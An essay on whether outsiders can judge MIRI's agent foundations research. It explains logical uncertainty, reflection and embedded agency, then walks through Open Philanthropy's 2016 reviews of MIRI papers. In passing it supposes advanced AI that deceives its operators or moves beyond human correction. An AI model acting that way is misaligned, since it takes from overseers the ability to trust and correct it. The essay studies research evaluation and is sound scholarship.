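# Can machine learning researchers judge theoretical AI safety research, and what makes it checkable by outsiders?

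## What agent foundations research is and what judging it involves

Agent foundations researchers study idealised mathematical models of reasoning and decision-making in the hope of making advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the agenda and has produced much of the work. MIRI calls the core of the agenda highly reliable agent design (HRAD). This is the search for complete, principled descriptions of good reasoning and good decisions, initially without regard to how quickly a computer could carry them out. The output is mostly definitions, theorems and open problems, with few experiments, and much of it has appeared on websites or as preprints rather than in journals.

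Proponents of agent foundations research argue that it counts as safety research because advanced AI systems may reach a point after which people can no longer correct them. Designers who lack a satisfactory account of how such a system ought to reason will make mistakes, they argue, and even a small mistake in a system that powerful could be disastrous. They conclude that somebody should work out the account before such systems are built. Many AI researchers share the worry but doubt that this work will help, because they expect the systems that people actually build to look nothing like the formal models.

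### Four problems and one digit of pi

In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein list four problems under highly reliable agent design (HRAD): logical uncertainty, decision theory, "Vingean reflection" (reasoning about agents like oneself, including more capable ones) and realistic world-models. Logical uncertainty arises, for example, when a program has to put a probability on the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 before computing the digit.

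Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out, such as a distant digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the source of the digit example, contrasts this with uncertainty about a coin toss that nobody in the room saw. Thinking harder can reveal the digit but not how the coin landed. Most people would give a 10% probability that the digit is, say, 7, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them. Ordinary probability theory rules that answer out. Call the claim that the digit is 7 φ, and suppose it is true. Then φ follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied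 to its negation gives φ probability 0. A perfect Bayesian reasoner therefore has to know every digit of pi already.

The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the rule until someone has proved the implication, but that leaves open which number to use in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers collect properties a good reasoner should have and look for a method with as many of them as possible. The requirement that the method be computable, for example, ruled out at least one published proposal. Other properties are weaker than they look. Beliefs that become consistent "in the limit" may still assign 100% to both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" until the program computes the digit.

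Decision theory becomes relevant when the program has to act. Suppose two computers run identical copies of it and each must bet on the digit. Both will make the same bet. If the program compares its options by varying its own bet while holding the other machine's bet fixed, it considers combinations of bets that cannot occur. It is hard to specify what the program should hold fixed instead, because its choice is itself the output of a computation. Supposing that it bet differently is therefore similar to supposing that the 87,653rd digit of pi were some other digit.

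Vingean reflection concerns delegation. The program might hand the bet to a faster successor that can compute the digit in time. It cannot check the successor by predicting each answer, since a program that could do that would not need a successor. It needs some general reason to trust the successor, and researchers want a formal theory of such reasons.

The last problem is that the program runs on a machine that is part of the world the program is trying to model. Classical theory mostly ignores this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, a Cartesian dualist because it acts on its environment from outside, and nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agents*, give the example of Alexei, a man playing a video game, who is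 safely outside the game's world, whereas a robot is part of the world it acts on. According to *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, an agent inside its world lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings.

People are still working on this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a best response for an agent that uses conditional probabilities to estimate what its own actions will bring about. The AIXI paper better illustrates why the field is hard to judge. The most obvious repair is to let one universal distribution predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, often without saying so, that this fails, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. A newcomer has little chance of telling which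 of a small field's shared beliefs have actually been proved.

### Five questions about a theorem

A reader of agent foundations research can ask five questions about a result: is it correct, is it new, was it hard to get, does it matter in its own field, and does it help make AI safe (its relevance)? A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, as a small invented theorem shows.

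Suppose that on day n a forecaster must state the probability that the nth digit of pi is a 7. It has only n steps of computing time, too few to compute the digit by any known method.

*Theorem.* Some forecaster's probabilities converge to the long-run frequency of 7s in pi, provided that this frequency exists.

*Proof.* On day n, compute roughly the first log n digits and announce the share of 7s among them. For large n, this takes far fewer than n steps. As n grows, the sample grows and the share approaches the frequency.

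The theorem is correct, and a mathematics student could check it quickly. It may be new, if only because nobody bothered to publish it, but it was not hard to prove and it matters to no one. A stronger theorem would drop the proviso and claim that the frequency of 7s exists and equals exactly one in ten. Nobody has proved that, or even that 7s keep appearing forever. A proof would be new and extremely hard, and number theorists would care a great deal. But someone trying to stop an AI system from deceiving its operators would learn nothing from it, since any sensible forecaster would announce about 10% without the proof.

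A result can also be important for safety even if it is easy to find and of no interest to mathematicians. For example, a three-line counterexample to a safety method that a laboratory was about to rely on might matter more than anything else written that year.

Each question requires different evidence. A proof settles correctness for those who can follow it. Judging novelty requires knowing the literature, which here may span four disciplines. Specialists judge difficulty mostly by how long they think the work would have taken them. Judgments of significance depend on taste, especially where nobody agrees what a solution looks like. Judging relevance requires a forecast of how future AI systems will work, and the proof contains no information about that. When the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned reviews of MIRI's papers in 2016, it treated relevance and technical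 progress as separate questions, and its programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance.

Some of the work has no theorem to check. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe *Embedded Agency* as an informal survey of obstacles. The closest a reader can come to checking it for correctness is to judge, by argument, whether the obstacles are real.

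### Who the outsiders are, and what peer review does

An outsider here is a competent researcher who is not in the group that produced the work and does not share its unwritten context. Outsiders' training varies widely. Machine learning engineers know how to judge an experiment, such as whether the baseline was fair and whether the effect survives a change of dataset, but agent foundations papers seldom contain experiments. Learning theorists know convergence proofs and computational cost, and would immediately understand the forecaster theorem. Logicians can check anything about provability and self-reference, though their training doesn't teach them how neural networks behave. Philosophers know the decision puzzles and the arguments about rational betting, but may have to take the complexity theory on trust. Most funders can check none of it and still have to decide whether to fund it.

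*Logical Induction* draws on nearly all of these skills. It studies beliefs about statements in a formal language such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Its central condition concerns trading strategies that a computer can run in polynomial time, and the paper relates this condition to "Dutch book" arguments, in which irrational beliefs expose a person to bets that guarantee a loss. It also proves results about calibration. With appendices, it runs to more than 120 pages. A specialist in just one of these areas could vouch for only part of the paper.

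Peer review is the usual way to make such judgments. Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, an editor asks a few independent specialists in its subject to look for errors, compare the result with earlier work, and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Done well, peer review addresses the first four questions, although a referee with a few weeks to review a hundred pages of appendix will not check every line. It rarely addresses the fifth, because referees for a logic journal have no reason to ask whether a theorem makes AI safer.

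Peer review also requires a subfield from which the editor can pick referees. MIRI's work does not always fall within one, so, as Open Philanthropy observed, relatively few people clearly have the right context to evaluate it. Referees from a neighbouring discipline will ask what a result contributes to that discipline, and it may not contribute much. MIRI's researchers also often have little reason to keep submitting a paper, because a nonprofit has no tenure committee to satisfy and MIRI has treated its freedom from the pressure to publish as an advantage. Peer review did work where a subfield existed, as when a conference on interactive theorem proving in 2015 included a MIRI paper about the proof assistant HOL, software that verifies formal proofs step by step.

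### Judging experts without being one

Anyone who cannot check the work has to judge the people who did it, or the people who vouch for it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably prefer one of two experts who disagree. He listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), signs of self-interest or bias, and track records.

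Arguments give a novice only limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other never does. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of expertise but cautions that skilled debaters can fake it.

Agreement looks stronger, and Goldman's treatment of it is the most useful part of the paper for a field this small. Let H be the claim that a theorem is correct, and let X and Y be two reviewers who both endorse it. The weight of their joint endorsement is a likelihood ratio, and it splits into two factors:

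[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

If each reviewer endorses 80% of correct theorems and 20% of incorrect ones, one endorsement multiplies the odds that a theorem is correct by 4, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 16. But if the second reviewer is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by 1, so it adds no evidence. This holds even if the second reviewer sometimes disagrees with the first. Ten enthusiastic colleagues who learned the subject from one another may therefore count for little more than one, and so may ten sceptics who all got their view of MIRI from the same conversation.

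As an example of bias, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole research community shares is harder for a novice to see. Both sides have something at stake here, since agent foundations researchers rely on donors who believe the work matters, and machine learning researchers have built careers on methods that MIRI considers inadequate.

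Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a statement that only an expert can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which takes an astronomer to predict but which anyone there can see on the day. The digit of pi is similar, since anyone with a laptop can check a prediction of it. But a claim that some theory of reasoning will keep advanced AI under control can be checked only once the AI exists, and its proponents themselves think that may be too late to act on the answer. Goldman reaches a mixed conclusion about novices in general, and the conclusion about their ability to judge relevance should be more pessimistic.

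In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen defines a cognitive island as a field in which only an expert can recognise an expert. Such a field is both "subtle", meaning that outsiders have no test of success in it, and "isolated", meaning that no field with such a test depends on it. Number theory is a plausible example of a subtle field, and Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof from machine-generated nonsense. Particle physics is also subtle, but it is not isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Peer review gains authority with outsiders in a similar way. An aeronautical engineer's publications impress Nguyen because planes rarely crash, which gives him reason to trust the discipline's internal standards.

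By this test, agent foundations is only partly an island. Its proofs connect to mathematics and computer science, which have repeatedly earned outsiders' trust, so an outsider can hire a logician to check whether the proofs are correct. Outsiders can't check its relevance in the same way, because no engineer yet relies on a theory of logical uncertainty to keep a product from failing. Nguyen calls this in-between case a "cognitive swamp", which seems about right.

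He sees a danger of runaway echo chambers on islands. People use their own judgment of a subject to choose its experts. If that judgment is badly off, they choose bad experts, who confirm the error. This can happen even when everyone is diligent and honest. A funder who finds the case for agent foundations compelling will tend to pick advisers who agree, and a funder with a deep learning background will tend to pick advisers who do not. For the same reason, people who disagree about an island will not agree on who is qualified to referee, so they cannot settle the matter by appointing someone.

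Nguyen argues that a complete novice in such a field is stuck, but that someone with partial competence can find people who are better. His example is an academic adviser who keeps answering one's considered views with arguments that one comes to recognise as superior. A learning theorist could identify a good agent foundations researcher in this way, or discover that the field had no expertise to find. But this would take a long exchange, and a referee's report is usually based on a single reading.

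## Twelve researchers review MIRI's papers, 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy did an unusually thorough review of MIRI's research to decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The twelve reviewers were four AI researchers who served as Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey also spent 100 hours studying the research, which included many conversations with MIRI staff. At the end, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to discuss the work's quality and relevance.

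The five items were chosen to favour newer staff, rather than simply to show MIRI's best work, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what another hire would add. It also preferred to avoid older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. All five items belonged to highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection, or reasoning about systems like oneself. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. No academic reviewed the fifth item, a result not yet written up, which Garrabrant and colleagues posted that September as *Logical Induction*.

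Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by academics and four by advisers. One adviser did not give permission to publish, and the reviews of an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy stayed private. Open Philanthropy counts eight external reviewers, but the assignments it describes add up to only seven external reviews.

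### What Open Philanthropy asked

The academics and the advisers filled in different forms. Open Philanthropy asked the academics who else worked on similar questions, what the conclusions would add to existing knowledge if correct, whether the argument was logically defensible, and whether the paper drew on the right earlier work. It also asked how long other people would need to get comparable results, as a measure of difficulty. The sample answers ranged from a month for a graduate student to six months for one of the few people in the field who could do it.

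This form had no instruction to check the proofs line by line, and its question about novelty assumed the results were correct. The question about significance covered only how much the academics learned from the results about "good reasoning under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning with too little time to compute everything. MIRI hoped to learn about this from the papers. A specialist in online learning could therefore report that a paper did little for MIRI's purpose without saying whether it mattered to online learning.

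The advisers' form was mostly about relevance. They had to say which obstacle to safe AI the work might help remove, whether that obstacle was real, how far the paper went towards removing it, and how promising the work looked compared with other approaches. They could also comment, if they wished, on novelty, technical quality and difficulty.

### A theorem prover that reasons about itself

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the best received of the three papers and had already passed peer review for the 2015 conference on theorem proving. It concerns software that updates itself. Suppose an operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version, the system checks a proof that the new version will obey the rule. The new version will later do the same for its own successor, so the old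 version needs a proof that whatever the new version proves is true. If both use the same logic, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents this, because a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove even its own consistency.

Fallenstein and Kumar get around this by letting each version rely on slightly weaker assumptions than the one before. They assume that n "inaccessible cardinals" exist, which are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove there are any. If a statement follows from the existence of n of them, it is true provided that n + 1 exist. A program that assumes ten can therefore rely on the proofs of a successor that assumes nine, which can rely on the proofs of a successor that assumes eight, and so on. Fallenstein and Kumar also wrote software that proves these reflection theorems automatically in HOL.

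Only one academic reviewed this paper, because Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding anyone with the right background. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world could start a project like this right away, since it needs a rare combination of metamathematics and programming skill. One of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, though the time needed for the conceptual design would be harder to predict. The reviewer considered the main idea partly familiar. Specialists already knew informally that some layering was necessary, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for it in another proof assistant, Coq. The new parts seemed to be the connection to self-updating software and the first working machinery for arbitrarily many layers of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic.

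The same reviewer noticed that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which software needs in order to approve its own successors, and that they had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. Probably only a specialist would have caught the missing checker. MIRI's executive director, Soares, accepted the reviewer's overview in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He reported that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, which was going slowly because of rough edges in HOL itself. However, the reviewer only presumed that Fallenstein and Kumar had tested their software, and did not mention running it.

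One adviser wrote that they were "not really qualified" to comment on the paper's technical merit. The other said something similar but added that it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew.

The two advisers said much more about relevance, and both doubted that the obstacle was real. The first expected future AI systems to reason by heuristics and use logic only where it helps, so a problem about systems that prove theorems about themselves would seldom arise. This adviser also thought there were easier solutions, such as adding axioms that let agents approve successors down to some fixed depth, which resembles the tower that the academic had credited the paper with building. The second thought that a system would probably avoid the problem if it reasoned with probabilities and judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use, but warned that anyone who found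 the case clear-cut had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. Despite their shared doubts, they rated the work differently. The first called it "less promising than usual", while the second rated it about as promising as other safety research, partly because this adviser thought most of that research was equally speculative.

### Probabilities for computations nobody has run

Ordinary probability theory requires a program to be certain about every digit of pi, while consistency "in the limit" allows it arbitrary beliefs about a digit until it has computed that digit. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) look for a compromise that constrains the program's beliefs earlier.

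Let M be a program that gives each statement φ a probability M_n(φ) at stage n of its thinking. A sequence of statements φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is "quickly computable" if a machine can write down the nth statement in time polynomial in n, even if proving or refuting the statement would take vastly longer. M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
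2. M_n(φ_n) settles on some value whenever the sequence is quickly computable and each statement provably implies the next.
3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) goes to 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and one can prove, for every n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

Condition 3 is the main reason M ends up giving equivalent statements nearly the same probability before it could prove them equivalent. Suppose that φ_n and ψ_n are always equivalent, but that the shortest proof of this grows so fast with n that M cannot find it in time. Exactly one of φ_n, not-φ_n and a contradiction is true, so their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit. Because ψ_n is equivalent to φ_n, the same holds for ψ_n, not-φ_n and a contradiction. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves M_n(φ_n) − M_n(ψ_n), which must therefore go to 0.

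Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that some program meets all three conditions. They start from a process that draws programs at random, favouring simple ones, and treats their output as claims about which statements are true. It accepts any claims that are consistent with those it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. No program can carry out this process exactly, but one can approximate it.

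One academic wrote that the theorems seemed correct and the other that the argument was logically defensible, though neither reported checking a proof in detail. One left the question about difficulty blank, and the other said they could not judge it. Both mostly asked why anyone should want these particular conditions.

For example, one reviewer saw no reason to care about the sequences in condition 2, in which each statement implies the next. Garrabrant and colleagues need the condition to prove that M gives probabilities approaching zero to the later members of an endless list of mutually exclusive statements. That gives the condition a mathematical use, but it doesn't show that a real decision-maker would need it. The reviewer also pointed out that the program's running time is double-exponential. If stage n took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage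 6 about 18 billion billion. A decision-maker in a hurry would have to stop early, with no way to tell how far M's current answer was from its final one. The reviewer suspected that no algorithm could determine that distance.

The other academic wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older methods do not. The digits of pi would not have been such an example, because the conditions make the probabilities of the ten possible digits sum to 1 but do not determine how that total is divided, so they do not require 10% for a 7. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered a more technical one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these axioms as independent, which makes the probability that all of them hold zero, so the reasoner can never take arithmetic as given. Soares also wrote that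 to him a "doubly exponential" running time mainly meant "computable", since the existing ideals of induction are not computable. The two sides could agree that the theorem was correct and still disagree about its value, because the reviewers wanted something that a reasoner with limited time could use, while MIRI was looking for a first computable version of an ideal.

The adviser whose review is public raised an objection more directly about safety. All three conditions concern limits, so they do not constrain M at any particular moment. A program that was certain of 1 + 1 = 3 for its first billion stages could still be inductively coherent if it corrected itself later. A program that failed to notice many patterns could be quite safe if it was suitably unsure of its answers. The adviser wanted to know whether a system was behaving reasonably now. As an example of good research on this,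 they cited work on Q-learning, a standard method for training AI systems by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and a later version, double Q-learning, corrects the error. The adviser rated *Inductive Coherence* somewhere between having "no special claim to relevance" and being less promising than usual, but thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

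### The weighted average and the growing batches of coins

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, approach logical uncertainty from machine learning. Online learning studies forecasters that predict one outcome after another and learn from the results. The forecaster often consults a set of "experts", which are rival prediction rules, and tries to do about as well as the best of them. In this paper the outcomes stand for the results of larger and larger computations, so the wait for feedback grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues present an algorithm called EvOp and compare it with an expert that is "Bayes-optimal" on some subsequence of the outcomes, meaning that it always makes the best prediction the observations so far allow. They prove that if feedback on that expert's predictions always arrives eventually,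 the gap between EvOp's loss and the expert's loss on each prediction in the subsequence goes to zero.

Two academics, here called A and B, reviewed the paper. Reviewer A, who knew the literature on delayed feedback in detail, asked why the paper had not used the exponentially weighted average forecaster, "the simplest algorithm of all". This algorithm gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as the expert's losses add up, and it predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions. Reviewer A thought it should handle delays as well as any other algorithm, and that if it did not, the paper should at least explain why. Soares replied that Section 3 of the paper contains an environment designed to make the forecaster fail.

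In that environment, somebody flips a fair coin and the forecaster predicts the result once. The forecaster then predicts a second coin ten times, a third 100 times, a fourth 1,000 times, and so on, learning each coin's result only after making all the predictions for it. If the forecaster gives heads a probability p, its loss is (1 − p)² when the coin lands heads and p² when it lands tails. There are three experts. One always says heads with certainty, one always says tails with certainty, and one always says 50%. The last is Bayes-optimal, because nobody has any information about the current coin. Suppose the first three coins land tails, tails, heads.

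| Expert | Coin 1, tails (1 prediction) | Coin 2, tails (10) | Coin 3, heads (100) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Always tails | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 | 27.75 |

The expert that always predicts heads now has the best record, although it was wrong about two coins out of three. If each unit of loss multiplies an expert's weight by e to the power −½, its advantage of 16.75 over the 50% expert gives it more than 4,000 times as much weight. The weighted average therefore predicts heads with a probability of about 99.99%, and does so 1,000 times before any feedback arrives. The fourth coin is also fair. The loss per prediction is almost nothing if it lands heads and almost 1 if it lands tails, so the expected loss is about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Over the batch, the weighted average has an expected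 loss of about 500, while the 50% expert loses 250.

More data does not help, because each batch is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined. The gambler who matched the latest coin therefore always has the best total, and the weighted average always follows that gambler into the next batch. Garrabrant and colleagues give the 0.25 and the growing batches, and the 0.5 follows from these, so Soares's reply was right.

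Making later predictions count for less fixes the problem in this environment, but not in general. If the loss on the nth prediction is weighted in proportion to 1/n, every coin here carries about equal weight, and the gamblers lose their advantage. But an opponent can make the batches grow much faster, so that the kth coin repeats 10 to the power 10ᵏ times. The sum of 1/n over each batch is then again about ten times as large as over the previous one, and the weighted average fails in the same way.

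EvOp avoids the problem by counting only some predictions when it compares two experts. After counting a prediction on which they disagree, it waits for feedback on that prediction before counting another. A batch of 1,000 predictions therefore counts once, just as a batch of ten does, and the gambler's average loss of 0.5 per coin soon shows up as worse than 0.25. This waiting makes EvOp slow to learn. After more than a million predictions, it has data from only seven coins. Garrabrant and colleagues write that calling their bounds on its speed "weak" is an understatement.

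Reviewer A's question was still fair. In Section 3, Garrabrant and colleagues say that any predictor that weights a mixture of forecasters by their regret will have trouble, but they do not mention the weighted average by name. Also, an environment built to defeat a method does not show that the method would do badly on real computations. They suggest that large physics simulations could contain many correlated chaotic parts that behave like the coins, but they do not test this.

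Reviewer B doubted the coin example for a different reason. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to argue that regret, the amount by which a forecaster's loss exceeds that of the best expert, is a poor measure when delays have no limit. B believed that always saying 50% has vanishing regret in expectation, which would make a new measure unnecessary. Whether B was right depends on whether one averages over the coins before or after picking the best expert. If one averages first, each gambler loses 0.5 per prediction and nobody beats the 50% expert, so its regret is zero. But when the best expert is picked separately for each run of coins, some gambler has always just matched the largest batch. In the table, that gambler is ahead by 16.75 over 111 predictions, or 15%, and the lead at the end of a batch never falls below 15%. The September 2016 version of the paper picks the expert before averaging,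 so its claim is correct under its own definition. Soares wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of B's review and did not address this point.

### Gaps in the proof of Lemma 7

Reviewer A also read the proofs closely and concluded that they did not establish the results. The problem was in Lemma 7 (which corresponds to Lemma 1 in the September version), a main step in proving the paper's main theorem. According to the lemma, a Bayes-optimal expert's score in EvOp's comparisons, where higher is worse, stays bounded with probability 1. Without this guarantee, EvOp might abandon the best expert because of a long run of bad luck.

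The argument resembles a proof that a gambler in a slightly unfavourable game will never get far ahead. Let G_i stand for everything the forecaster has observed before the ith comparison. The argument requires that, given G_i, the rival expert's lucky gains average out to zero. A pointed out that the definition of G_i depended on the total number of comparisons, which is random and can depend on later observations. G_i might therefore contain a little information about the future, and the average might not be zero.

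The other main gap is easier to see. The authors had an inequality that limits the probability that a random sum is at least a fixed number M, but they applied it with a random quantity in place of M. A showed why this is invalid by letting M be the random sum itself. The sum is always at least as large as itself, so the probability is 1, yet the inequality would give a number below 1. A also noted that the authors had asserted without proof that the sequence G₁, H₁, G₂, H₂ and so on forms a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before, and that Lemma 8 had similar problems.

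None of this showed that the theorem was false. A suspected that the authors could repair the proof "with considerable effort", and suggested handling the random quantity by proving the inequality for every fixed number of comparisons and then combining the cases. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the authors, posted clarifications, which the authors added to the paper. The September version explains that past observations alone determine which prediction EvOp will use for its next comparison, so knowing which one it will use reveals nothing about the future. It also sums over the possible numbers of comparisons, much as A had proposed. The published reviews do not include a second report from A on whether these changes were enough.

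The other two readers did not find these gaps. B complained of "hand-waving" and asked for tighter proofs without pointing to a faulty step in the lemma. The adviser called the technical quality reasonable. If Open Philanthropy had assigned the paper only to them, the faults in Lemma 7 would probably have remained.

### Two specialists on the same literature

A and B disagreed about earlier work. B knew of no other paper on unbounded delays and called the setup "pretty novel". A listed nine related works and said the authors had misdescribed one of them. According to A, a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári already covers unbounded delays, as long as the delays grow more slowly than the time elapsed. A said much the same of a 2015 paper by Quanrud and Khashabi, which the authors had missed. The September version itself cites three earlier attempts at unbounded delays, so B's statement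 was too strong.

The paper was still new, though in a narrower way than its introduction or reviewer B suggested. The condition A described does not hold in the coin environment, where the first prediction of each batch waits for feedback about nine times as long as the time already elapsed. A agreed that neither the paper's impossibility result nor its positive theorem had appeared before, but thought the impossibility result trivial. If feedback on prediction n takes exponentially long in n to arrive, then after T steps the forecaster has seen only about log T results and cannot determine which expert to follow.

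They disagreed more about how difficult the results were. Reviewer A thought that a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could replicate them in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. Reviewer B thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two", reasoning that the paper shows only that an algorithm finishes in finite time. The main theorem, however, is that EvOp's predictions converge to the best available ones, and three MIRI researchers had not managed a clean proof at the first attempt. A's estimate therefore looks better founded, at least for the proof.

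Soares agreed with B that the EvOp algorithm was easy to come up with. According to their published notes, the adviser guessed from the abstract alone that the algorithm might wait for each result before learning from the next. They hoped this was not the actual algorithm, since that "would be pretty lame", and dropped the idea when they realised that some results might never arrive. EvOp is a more careful version of the same idea.

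A and B agreed about the paper's significance. A found it almost self-defeating to answer a question about limited computing power with an algorithm that may consult infinitely many experts. B considered the setup too general and unrealistic. The adviser thought the paper avoided the hard part by assuming that some expert is already right about long computations as well as short ones. Soares granted that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling on its own.

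This adviser nevertheless gave the fullest argument for why logical uncertainty might matter to safety, based partly on conversations with the other reviewers. A learning system can go wrong because none of the hypotheses it considers is true, and such errors are very hard to reason about. If the system considers every program up to some large size, one of them may well be true, but the system cannot run them all. A good theory of uncertainty about computations would then help determine how uncertain the system should be. The adviser was not fully convinced, because even a very large set of hypotheses can be wrong in some subtle way, and preferred to build systems that tolerate such mistakes. But they thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's approach.

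### Which of the five questions the reviews settled

The reviews were most useful for checking correctness, although Open Philanthropy had not asked about it directly. A's report led to a better proof. But no reviewer vouched for a complete proof, and the only evidence for *Inductive Coherence* is one remark that the theorems seemed correct. On novelty, one well-informed reviewer gave a clear answer about the reflection paper. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, a funder has to compare two reports that disagree, which it can do only if it understands enough of the mathematics to see what they disagree about.

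The reviewers gave a credible estimate of difficulty for the reflection paper, none for *Inductive Coherence*, and two incompatible ones for *Asymptotic Convergence*. They did not have to say whether the papers mattered in their own fields. The reviewer of the reflection paper came closest to doing so, by saying what the paper added to existing work on proof assistants.

The advisers judged the papers' relevance, and they were better placed than the academics to forecast how AI systems would work. None of their four public reviews rated a paper as more promising than other safety research. Their reasons concerned questions that a reader can examine without following the proofs: whether future systems will reason by heuristics, whether guarantees that hold in the limit apply to a system that has to act now, and whether anyone will understand future systems well enough to apply a theory to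 them.

### The verdict and the grant

Summarizing the public and private reviews, Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It called the reflection paper a notable exception and said Kosoy's draft had received very mixed reviews. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if somebody pursued it well.

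Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much work the papers represented in total. It summarised their answer as roughly what one might expect an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student to produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would have done substantially more. This estimate came from the advisers, not the academics, and it included the reflection paper. Both advisers whose reviews of that paper were published had declined to judge its technical merit, and its academic reviewer had estimated that about 20 people were ready to attempt it.

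The grant was for $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. The alternative had been about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy admitted that one could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It gave MIRI some money despite its low opinion of the papers because MIRI had been early in describing the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and the support might bring more technical people into the field. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its assessment, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

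It expected to renew the grant the following year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. By then it would probably want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or other evidence that MIRI was doing good.

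## How much the reviewers' lukewarm verdict proves

Before the 2016 reviews began, Nick Beckstead, the programme officer who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say. He thought the predictions might help him interpret the results. Soares replied with a list of probabilities and later published it with his comments on the reviews. The list matters because MIRI's main defence against a lukewarm verdict was that outsiders with little time would have given one whether or not the work was good.

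### Scoring the forecasts

Soares estimated how likely reviewers were to find each paper bad, "meh" or good. He expected most academics to accept the mathematics in *Inductive Coherence* as correct, but to doubt that it was hard and to be unsure what problem it solved. He expected *Asymptotic Convergence* to do worse because it does not really fit within online learning. He also predicted complaints that it ignored the field's standard simplifications, and Reviewer A and one of the advisers did make that complaint.

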